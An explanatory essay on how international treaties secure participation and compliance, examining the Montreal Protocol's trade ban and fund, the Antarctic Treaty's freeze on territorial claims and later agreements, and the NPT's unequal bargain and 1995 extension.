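Article 4 of the protocol required members to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and the other listed substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A 1990 amendment banned exporting the original substances to non-members from 1993. Members also agreed to stop importing products from non-members that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered extending the import ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts judged this impracticable and it never took effect.

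A country outside the treaty can avoid the trade ban if it shows the members that it meets the same controls. The rule therefore penalises free riding rather than non-membership, which Barrett considers necessary for sanctions to be acceptable.

Trade bans often lack credibility because they also hurt the states that impose them, but the protocol's members had their own reason to impose one. If some countries cut production while others did not, factories and sales would move to the countries without limits, a problem economists call leakage. Blocking imports from those countries protected the members' industries and kept leakage from offsetting their cuts. The protocol also limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member cannot meet its target by closing factories and buying the same chemicals abroad.

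The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Industrial countries dominated the market for these chemicals in 1987, so a country that stayed out faced losing its best suppliers and its best customers. A ban like this needs a product that outsiders want and members largely control, which is why some proposals for AI agreements focus on advanced chips.

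The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. Any group of countries with more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked it by not ratifying. Barrett and Dannenberg regard this requirement as an example of the threshold in their model, chosen with the tipping point in mind. The match is only approximate, because the model's threshold is a number of identical states, while the negotiators counted tonnes of chemicals. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed.

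Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the trade restrictions and argues that the threat was enough. That is hard to prove, because the restrictions would also have gone unused if states had joined for other reasons. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tries to distinguish these explanations by analysing the dates on which states ratified. Ratifications could cluster simply because the case for joining grew stronger each year, so Wagner's model allows the benefit of membership to rise over time. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, Wagner found that early ratifications still led other states to ratify, because of the trade restriction. This is the best statistical support for the tipping account, although it comes from one treaty.

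### Making membership affordable

In the late 1980s developing countries used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals but expected to use much more, and they argued that rich countries had caused the problem. If developing countries had stayed out of the protocol and built their own CFC industries, they could have undone much of its benefit. The protocol gave them two inducements to join.

One inducement to join was extra time for developing countries. Under Article 5, those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay the controls for ten years, provided they stayed below that level. They then had to make the same cuts as everyone else. When members later tightened the protocol to require a complete phase-out, developing countries had to meet the same requirement by a later date.

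The other inducement was money. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. A committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries runs it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008) puts its initial resources at $240 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. Members agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

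In the illustrative model, the fund lowers the tipping point. If it paid 2 of a state's cost of 3.5, that state would want to join once 55 others had, instead of 75. Barrett argues that industrial countries were willing to make their own cuts, so the difficult part was getting them to pay for other countries' cuts. The payments also made the trade ban easier to defend, because poor countries facing it had been offered help with the cost of joining.

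### Producers with something to sell

Chemical companies opposed regulation for more than a decade after scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974. According to Sunstein, American industry began to change its position in 1986, apparently because it was making progress on safe substitutes. Companies could not sell much of a more expensive substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal, and a worldwide phase-out solved that problem. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

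Barrett makes the same point about the industry as a whole. The companies that made CFCs were in the best position to make the substitutes, and the treaty created a market for those substitutes by phasing out CFCs. Kyoto offered oil and coal producers nothing comparable. This may be the hardest feature of the Montreal Protocol to copy, because negotiators can write a trade rule or create a fund, but they cannot make the regulated industry the one best placed to supply the alternative.

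### From a partial cut to a phase-out

The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the European Community preferred a freeze, so in 1987 the negotiators compromised on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. They also agreed to freeze three halons, chemicals used mainly in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

Tightening a treaty normally requires each member to ratify the change, and those that do not remain bound only by the old limits. The protocol avoids this for chemicals already on its list by letting members change the timetable or size of the cuts through an "adjustment" rather than an amendment. Members try to agree by consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the industrial ones. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the depositary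 circulates it. A government that objects can still withdraw, but leaving takes a year, and it would then face the trade ban.

Members soon used this procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs and halons by 2000. In 1992 they moved the dates for industrial countries forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs. Barrett notes that members had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times by 1998. In 2007 they sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone.

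Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so the threat of trade restrictions can apply to each amendment separately.

The most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, extended the protocol to climate policy. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that companies adopted because they do not damage the ozone layer. Barrett wrote in 2008 that, for this reason, the protocol could not regulate HFCs directly, but the members added them eight years later. Most industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, and India and several other hot countries by 85 per cent by 2047. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 states have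 ratified it.

The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading HFCs with states that have not ratified it does not begin until 2033. Most governments ratified well before then, which suggests that the threat of losing trade does not fully explain why they joined. They may have been anticipating the ban, or they may have expected the market to move to newer refrigerants anyway. The United States ratified in 2022, but Congress had already required a similar cut in a December 2020 law supported by companies that made the replacements.

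### Whether the United States would have acted alone

Sunstein has a simpler explanation for the protocol's success. He argues that the United States expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that cutting CFCs made sense whatever other countries did. His figures for the Montreal Protocol come from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* and a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so he and Barrett do not disagree about the numbers. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, Sunstein uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

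| Agreement and who benefits | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, United States, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, United States, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Kyoto, whole world | 96 | 217 to 338 | −119 to −242 |

The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

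Most of the Montreal Protocol's estimated benefits are avoided deaths. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. The value of these benefits over such a long period depends heavily on how much analysts think each life is worth and how far they discount future harm. But the estimated benefit of the United States acting alone was 65 times the cost, so the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had been wrong by a large factor. President Reagan's budget office opposed strong controls, but an analysis by his Council of Economic Advisers found the costs far lower and the benefits far higher than expected, which helped settle the dispute in the EPA's favour.

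Barrett accepts part of this. Barrett wrote in 1998 that every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no other country did. In the model's terms, b was greater than c for those countries, so they had no reason to free ride. In Barrett's view, the treaty had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside it.

Scholars still disagree about how much the treaty's rules contributed. Barrett thinks they contributed a great deal and writes that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* places them among several favourable conditions, including scientific agreement, available substitutes and a danger that was easy to explain. The behaviour of European governments in 1987 counts against the strongest version of the view that states would have acted alone. Britain, France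 and Italy wanted to wait for more evidence, and Britain was protecting the interests of its largest chemical company. If the benefits of acting were far larger than the costs for these governments, they either did not know it or did not act on it. The legal scholar Daniel Magraw makes a related objection in a published response to Sunstein, arguing that governments may decide for reasons other than relative costs and benefits.

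The most plausible explanation is that national interest led the United States to push for a strong treaty, while the trade rules, the grace period and the fund led nearly every other state to join and stay. The American figures support this. The United States would have gained $1,352 billion by acting alone, but a further $2,202 billion depended on cuts by other countries.

### Kyoto and Paris

Kyoto had an entry threshold too. It required ratification by 55 states, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. But the treaty had no ban on trade with non-members or similar advantage for members, so reaching the threshold gave other countries no added reason to join. The United States signed in 1998 and never ratified. Its absence gave the remaining industrial countries bargaining power, and Canada and Japan won more generous accounting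 rules for their forests in exchange for ratifying. Kyoto took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified with a limit well above its actual emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing an emissions target was weak. A country that exceeded its limit in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next. But the next limit needed the country's consent, so it could insist on a generous one or refuse to take part. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, and in 2005 they were 25 per cent above it. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty.

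Sunstein's figures show why the United States in particular had little interest in Kyoto. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that the treaty's total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest. The estimates Sunstein reports are compatible with that, because worldwide trading in emission permits would reduce the global cost to $59 billion, below the $96 billion benefit. But the United States, whose participation the treaty needed, would still bear a cost of $91 billion for a benefit of $12 billion.

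Montreal's trade restrictions would have been difficult to apply to climate change. Almost every product involves greenhouse gas emissions, so a trade ban would have to cover nearly everything. Identical goods can have very different emissions depending on how their factories get electricity. Barrett also worries that governments would regard broad sanctions as illegitimate and retaliate. The European Union has since taken a narrower approach. From 2026 it charges importers of a few goods, including steel, cement and aluminium, for the emissions from making them. The charge depends on those emissions and any carbon price already paid, regardless of whether the exporting country belongs to a climate treaty.

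Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each member sets its own target, reports on it, and faces no penalty for missing it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of arrangement in another experiment, which Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes. Players agreed on a goal for a shared pot of chips and pledged contributions, knowing that they would lose most of their payout if the pot fell short of an uncertain threshold. Barrett (2016) reports that letting players review one another's pledges raised the goals and the pledges but not the contributions. This result is suggestive at most, since governments face voters and the press and so presumably care more about their reputations than players in a laboratory do. Barrett adds in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that, besides fearing free riding, a government may hold back because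 it has no assurance that others will act.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. In the same month, President Trump ordered US withdrawal from the parent climate convention. Other members could criticise these decisions, but the agreement gave them no way to penalise a country for leaving.

### Ozone recovery and support in 2026

The same administration has not taken the United States out of the Montreal Protocol. The country would gain little by leaving, since American companies stopped making CFCs for most uses decades ago and now sell the replacements. Leaving would also expose those companies to restrictions in almost every foreign market, because the protocol has 198 members, far above any plausible tipping point.

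Support for the newer commitments is less certain. In 2025 the EPA proposed relaxing some deadlines for ending the use of HFCs in new refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, but the proposal did not change the overall schedule for cutting HFC supply.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. UNEP's recovery dates come from a scientific assessment it organised with the World Meteorological Organization in 2022. Concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen since the mid-1990s, despite illegal CFC-11 emissions in the 2010s. US government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole the fifth smallest since 1992. One year is weak evidence of a trend, because Antarctic temperatures and winds change the hole's size considerably, and the holes from 2020 to 2023 were large.

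## How the Antarctic Treaty set its hardest disputes aside

The Antarctic Treaty has no trade ban to enforce it and no fund to pay for compliance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty*, no administrative body oversees it, although a technical secretariat works from Buenos Aires. But if the treaty ended, its members' old dispute over territory would reopen.

### A freeze on claims

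By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom had claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. In February 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Three years later Britain tried to take Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice, but neither accepted its jurisdiction. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims, and each maintained that it had grounds to make its own. The United States and Russia still hold that position, according to Arctic Portal's *The Antarctic Treaty*.

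During the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research in 1957 and 1958, twelve countries worked in Antarctica without settling who owned it. The same twelve then negotiated the treaty.

Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961), a state that signs does not give up its claim to sovereignty or weaken any basis it has for making one. Signing also does not affect its position on other states' claims. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

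Australia, for example, claims about 42 per cent of the continent, and China and Russia both run stations inside that area. Under the ordinary law of territory, long and peaceful occupation can become ownership, and a government that never protests can lose its claim. Without Article IV, Australia would have had to object to every station, and China and Russia would have had a reason to build more. Article IV removes both pressures by giving no legal weight to stations built while the treaty is in force. It also reduces the reward for ending the treaty, because under its text those stations would still carry no legal weight afterwards.

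The freeze left practical questions unanswered. Inspectors and exchanged scientists answer only to the courts of their own country, but if states disagree about who has jurisdiction over anyone else, such as a tourist, the treaty requires them only to consult. The treaty also left rights on the high seas untouched, so by itself it did little to control fishing.

### Science as the price of a vote

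Articles I and V contain the treaty's military and nuclear bans. Armed forces may still carry people and supplies for research, as Japan's navy does with its icebreaker. The two superpowers gave up little by accepting these bans in 1959. Neither had a military base in Antarctica to dismantle, and each wanted to be sure the other would not build one.

The twelve original signatories have permanent seats at the consultative meetings, where members make decisions. A state that joined later has a seat only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity", such as running a station or sending an expedition. Seventeen states now have seats on that condition, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026).

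Under this rule, a government that wants influence in Antarctica has to work within the treaty and pay for research, the one use of the continent that all the signatories supported. This helped the treaty in the 1980s, when Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against what critics saw as a club of rich countries. India and Brazil gained seats in 1983 and China in 1985, which probably weakened the campaign. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011.

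Each seat carries a veto over new measures, and the number of states with one has grown from 12 to 29.

### New agreements around an unchanged text

Members have never amended the 1959 treaty. They have negotiated separate agreements alongside it, each with its own members and voting rules, and so avoided reopening Article IV.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals convention | 1972 | 1978 | Bans the killing of some seals and caps catches of others |
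| Marine living resources convention | 1980 | 1982 | Created a commission that regulates fishing by consensus |
| Minerals convention | 1988 | Never | Would have allowed mining under conditions |
| Environmental protocol | 1991 | 1998 | Bans mining and requires environmental assessments |
| Annex VI to the protocol | 2005 | Not yet | Would make operators pay for environmental emergencies |

The minerals convention, adopted in Wellington in June 1988, never took effect. Its negotiators assumed that mining could be compatible with protecting the environment. On 22 May 1989 Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign it, and in August the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in calling for full environmental protection. The convention needed the support of the states that claimed territory, so these refusals ended it. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's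 *The Madrid Protocol*, governments then negotiated a replacement in less than a year and adopted it on 4 October 1991. Because the minerals convention was a separate agreement, members could drop it without changing the Antarctic Treaty.

*The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". Under Article 4, the protocol supplements the treaty without amending it. To protect the treaty's freeze on territorial claims, it bars courts and tribunals from using the protocol to rule on anything covered by Article IV of the treaty. A state must now also ratify the protocol before it can gain a voting seat at the treaty's meetings.

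The drafters made some later changes easier. An amendment to the annex on environmental assessment normally takes effect after a year unless a consultative party objects. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments work in a similar way, but a single state cannot block them.

Annex VI shows how slowly rules can take effect when every state must agree. It requires the organisers of expeditions and tours to prevent environmental accidents, respond to them and carry insurance. On 24 November 2026, more than 21 years after its adoption, Japan's cabinet decided to accept it. Eight more states, including the United States and China, must accept it before it takes effect, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

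### What became possible in 1991 and what changes in 2048

Neither the treaty nor the mining ban has an expiry date. In 1991, after the treaty had been in force for thirty years, consultative parties gained only the right to request the review conference described earlier.

Neither the treaty nor the ban on mining expires automatically in 2048, though press reports often say that one or the other will. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), published by a coalition of conservation groups, traces the mistake to Article 25 of the protocol, which allows a review conference once fifty years have passed since the protocol took effect on 14 January 1998. In 2016 the 29 consultative parties resolved to keep the ban, partly in response to such reports, according to Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban*.

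Until 2048, all the consultative parties must agree to any change in the protocol. After that, any one of them can request a conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of the protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of all current consultative parties have ratified it, including every one of the 26. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which became consultative parties later, would therefore be the only ones to lose their vetoes. Any proposal to lift the mining ban must also include a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable.

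The larger change from the April 1991 draft was to let parties leave the protocol. If a review conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and it has not taken effect three years later, any party may withdraw on two years' notice. The draft had required every consultative party to agree to any change, and the United States insisted on a looser rule.

A state could not lawfully leave by this route before 2053. At least 20 of the original 26 states would first have to vote for a mining regime, and too few states would then have to ratify it for it to take effect. A state that left would still belong to the 1959 treaty, which does not ban mining but prevents members from gaining territory through it. A mining company would have to invest in a site to which no government could give it undisputed title.

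### Whether the members gave up much

The treaty may have lasted because it required little of its members. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom criticised scholars who had concluded from high compliance rates that treaties seldom need enforcement. They pointed out that governments often choose to make treaties that require little change. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can usually gain more by breaking a deeper treaty, so the threat of punishment has to be stronger. States can comply almost perfectly with a shallow treaty that nobody enforces, but this does not show that a deep one would survive without enforcement.

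Much of the Antarctic record fits this argument. The seals convention limited an industry that barely existed in 1972 and has not revived. The superpowers agreed not to build military bases where they had none. Nobody could mine the continent at a profit when the treaty parties agreed to ban mining in 1991, and nobody can today.

The argument fits the territorial claims less well, since Argentina and Britain had come close to fighting over theirs. The two countries went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but the fighting stayed north of the treaty area and both remained members. Governments also seem to have placed some value on Antarctic minerals, since they spent six years negotiating the minerals convention and the United States bargained for a way out of the ban that replaced it.

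Early restraint is also arguably an achievement, because states may be able to agree on it only before they know who would gain from breaking it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one of the 29 consultative parties will eventually find a deposit worth 100 to it, and that mining the deposit will cost each of the others 10 in pollution and conflict. Before the discovery, each state has a 1 in 29 chance of gaining 100 and a 28 in 29 chance of losing 10. Each would lose about 6.2 on average, so all 29 prefer a ban. After the discovery, the state with the deposit prefers to mine and can veto a new ban. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, a ban agreed early is shallow when states sign it and becomes deep when someone finds the deposit.

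An early ban makes mining harder to start, because a state with a deposit must break a rule or go through a long exit procedure instead of blocking a proposal. States can still be tempted to mine later, and because the ban is untested, nobody can yet know whether it would stop a government from developing a large oil field. Krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, already have a market.

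### Krill, protected areas and surveys for oil

Companies turn krill into omega-3 supplements and animal feed. Since 1991 the commission created by the marine living resources convention has limited the krill catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean to 620,000 tonnes a year. In 2009 the fleets caught only 125,826 tonnes, about a fifth of the limit, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. The limit had little effect for more than thirty years. The fleets reached it in 2025, and the season ended early that year and again in August 2026. These early closures are better evidence than the mining ban because the limit now costs the fishing companies money, but they cover only two seasons.

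In 2009 the commission adopted a rule that spread the 620,000 tonnes of krill across several areas to protect animals that feed in one place. The rule needed renewal, and China and Russia blocked it in 2024, as *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) describes. Fleets could then take the whole catch from one area. *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (Marine Technology News, 2025), drawing on a statement by the conservation group WWF, attributes the early closure in 2025 to this change.

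The overall limit remained because it applies until members agree on something else. Norway, which along with China has one of the two largest fleets, proposed a higher catch in 2026 but could not get consensus. The consensus requirement therefore kept this limit in place, but it caused another rule to lapse because that rule, like New START, had to be renewed.

The commission promised in 2009 to create a network of marine protected areas, but it has established only two, most recently in the Ross Sea in 2016. At its meeting of 19 to 30 October 2026, China and Russia again blocked an Argentine and Chilean proposal to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, counts this as the tenth year in a row without a new area. China proposed its own protected area and, separately, a definition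 that would limit the size and duration of such areas and could allow fishing in them. Many members agreed to continue talks about the Peninsula before the next meeting, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

Russia's surveys of the seabed bear more directly on the mining ban. In 2020 the Russian state geological company Rosgeologia estimated that the basins around Antarctica could hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas, or roughly 500 billion barrels. The estimate is based on seismic surveys, not drilling, so it does not show that anyone could extract the oil at a profit. A British parliamentary committee discussed the surveys in May 2024. Russia says they are scientific research, which the protocol allows. Geologists use similar equipment to study the history of the ice and to look for oil, so other members would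 find it hard to prove a breach from the surveys alone.

### The 2026 consultative meeting

The consultative meetings have also deadlocked. At Hiroshima, from 11 to 21 May 2026, most members wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, a month after conservation scientists had classified it as endangered. China strongly opposed this, and Russia sided with China. Members also discussed how to manage tourism, which brought almost 120,000 visitors in the 2024–25 season, but agreed only to keep working on rules.

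The meeting did create two new specially protected areas and revise the management plans of thirteen others, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). Members also published the meeting's report in less than a month, and Walters (2026) suggests in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that this may be a record. Russia and Ukraine both still attend and vote, four years into a full-scale war.

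Disputes over new seats may do more lasting damage. Ukraine has blocked Belarus, and China and Russia have blocked Canada, according to Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction* (2026). Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center attributed the veto to Belarus's support for the Russian invasion and its research links with institutions in occupied Crimea. The center also objected that Belarus has only a seasonal station, a reason closer to the treaty's test for a seat. Türkiye's bid came close to agreement in private talks, and Colombia's was not quite ready, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*.

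No state has gained a vote since the Czech Republic in 2014. If research no longer earns a vote, governments have less reason to pay for it and to seek influence through the treaty. Canada would still gain little by leaving, since members without a vote remain free to do research and can apply again when the consultative parties meet in Incheon in May 2027.

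## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty holds states with unequal duties

The NPT divides its members more deeply than the Antarctic Treaty, which gives only some members a vote but holds all of them to the same restraints. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

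### What each side promised

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, under which the IAEA accounts for and inspects their nuclear material, in return for a recognised right to civil nuclear technology. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the states with weapons. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the British disarmament think tank BASIC, stresses that negotiators meant these parts of the treaty to work together.

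It is much easier to check the promises of the states without nuclear weapons than those of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors can compare a non-nuclear state's declared uranium with what they find. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline, provides for no inspectors and does not define how much progress is enough. The five can point out that the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Critics reply that all five are now modernising their forces and that China is expanding its own.

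France and China joined only in 1992. Israel, India and Pakistan never have, and all three have nuclear weapons.

### Why most members prefer to stay

A state without nuclear weapons benefits most from the NPT if its neighbours belong too. In 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince said that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Argentina and Brazil, which both ran nuclear programmes outside the treaty, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and joined the NPT later that decade.

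Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two rivals both belong to the treaty and that each values this state of affairs at 0. A state that builds the bomb gains 3 a year while its rival has none, but loses 5 a year once the rival catches up. If each state values next year at 95 per cent of this year, and the rival needs *y* years to catch up, building the bomb is worth

3(1 − 0.95^y)/0.05 − 5(0.95^y)/0.05 = 60 − 160 × 0.95^y.

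A state gains from leaving the NPT only if its rival needs 20 years or more to respond. A neighbour with reactors and trained engineers could probably respond much sooner, and inspections shorten the head start by giving that neighbour early warning. In Barrett's model of environmental treaties, the remaining members carry on when one leaves, but a departure from the NPT gives the leaver's neighbours a reason to leave as well.

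A state whose main adversary already has nuclear weapons loses less by leaving the treaty, because its exit cannot provoke that adversary into building a bomb. North Korea was in this position with the United States.

Alliances give other states a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty countries, several of which have the industry to build a bomb. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to drop a secret nuclear weapons programme. In April 2023, when polls showed that most South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, the two governments issued a joint declaration in which the United States offered closer consultation on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

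A state that leaves may also lose its supply of reactor fuel and equipment, and other states may impose sanctions on it. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions have worked mainly by deterring governments from starting a weapons programme. Since the late 1970s, when the threat became credible, it has deterred most countries that depend on the United States, and those that went ahead had little to lose. Sanctions therefore look ineffective if one counts only the cases where they were imposed.

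### Whether alliances or the treaty do the work

One view is that states go without nuclear weapons because an ally protects them or because nobody threatens them, and that they join the NPT only after making that choice. Another is that membership itself changes behaviour, because inspectors make secret work riskier and a government faces consequences for breaking a public promise.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, used data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how a country's circumstances affected its chance of exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. Countries in a threatening environment were more likely to move towards a bomb, and those with a great power's security guarantee were less likely to do so. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, used statistical tests and a case study of South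 Korea, and also found that guarantees reduce proliferation.

Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, analysed starting a weapons programme separately from possessing weapons. They found that NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but they found no sign that the treaty had deterred proliferation worldwide.

Simply comparing members with non-members cannot settle the dispute, because governments that do not want a bomb are the most willing to join. To try to remove this bias, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) drew on each state's record with other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, then compared members and non-members with similar inclinations. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the strongest statistical evidence that the NPT has an effect of its own, although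 a state's record with other treaties may be a poor guide to what its leaders privately think about the bomb.

All these studies rely on few cases, because only around thirty states have seriously considered building nuclear weapons and only ten have built them. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, warn that findings can depend on how researchers date and classify a few programmes.

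Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs outside the treaty, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal before its first test. No other member has tested a weapon after promising to go without one. This record could mean that the treaty restrains its members, or that governments determined to have a bomb stay out or leave first.

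The two explanations may be less opposed than they look. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) describes the NPT as a bargain in which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to keep its own allies from getting nuclear weapons. An American guarantee made it safe for West Germany to forgo them, and by joining the treaty West Germany gave Moscow a formal, inspected commitment to do so. NTI credits the treaty and "the broader nonproliferation architecture it supports" with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Because this claim covers the whole system, it does not show how much the treaty itself contributed.

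### The bargain of 1995

When the members met in New York in April 1995 to decide how long the treaty would last, the states without nuclear weapons had leverage they have not had since. The five nuclear-weapon states and their allies wanted an unlimited term. Some non-aligned states preferred successive 25-year periods, which would have let them judge progress on disarmament before each renewal. Egypt and other Arab states objected to a permanent commitment while Israel remained outside the treaty.

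Canada collected signatures from more than a hundred states, a majority, supporting indefinite extension. South Africa proposed linking the extension to a set of principles on disarmament. The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, combined the proposals into a package that members accepted on 11 May without a vote.

The package had three parts besides the extension. Members agreed to hold stronger reviews of the treaty every five years. They adopted a list of goals, including completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. A resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The extension was legally binding, whereas the other parts were political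 commitments.

Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but nine states that must ratify it before it takes effect, including China, Russia and the United States, have not done so (Kimball 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). Negotiations on fissile material have never begun. Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, counts the 13 disarmament steps that members agreed to in 2000 among the successes of the review process. One of those steps was to preserve and strengthen the ABM Treaty, which the United States left two years later. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, about two-thirds of the opening speeches at the 2005 conference called for more progress on the 13 steps.

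The Middle East promise has caused the most trouble. The 2010 conference called for a 2012 meeting on the zone and a facilitator to arrange it. In Global Issues' *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010), John Burroughs of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy called this the conference's one concrete achievement. The National Interest's *A Missed Nonproliferation Opportunity* explains that Israel was willing to discuss nuclear weapons only as part of the region's wider security problems. The meeting did not take place in 2012, and the 2015 review conference failed because of a dispute over how to revive it. The United Nations has hosted talks on the zone since 2019, without Israel or the United States.

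The states without nuclear weapons have a grievance over these failures because, in return for the promises, they gave up the chance to withhold or shorten an extension, and they cannot get it back. If they had chosen another 25-year period in 1995, it would have run out in 2020. The five nuclear-weapon states would have had a stronger reason to keep their promises, but members would also have had to renew the treaty when relations among the great powers were already poor, the situation in which New START ended.

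### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, at Moscow's urging and with the promise of Soviet power reactors. Members must bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but North Korea's did not take effect until April 1992. Its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon operated for about six years without international inspection. Inspectors' measurements then suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites.

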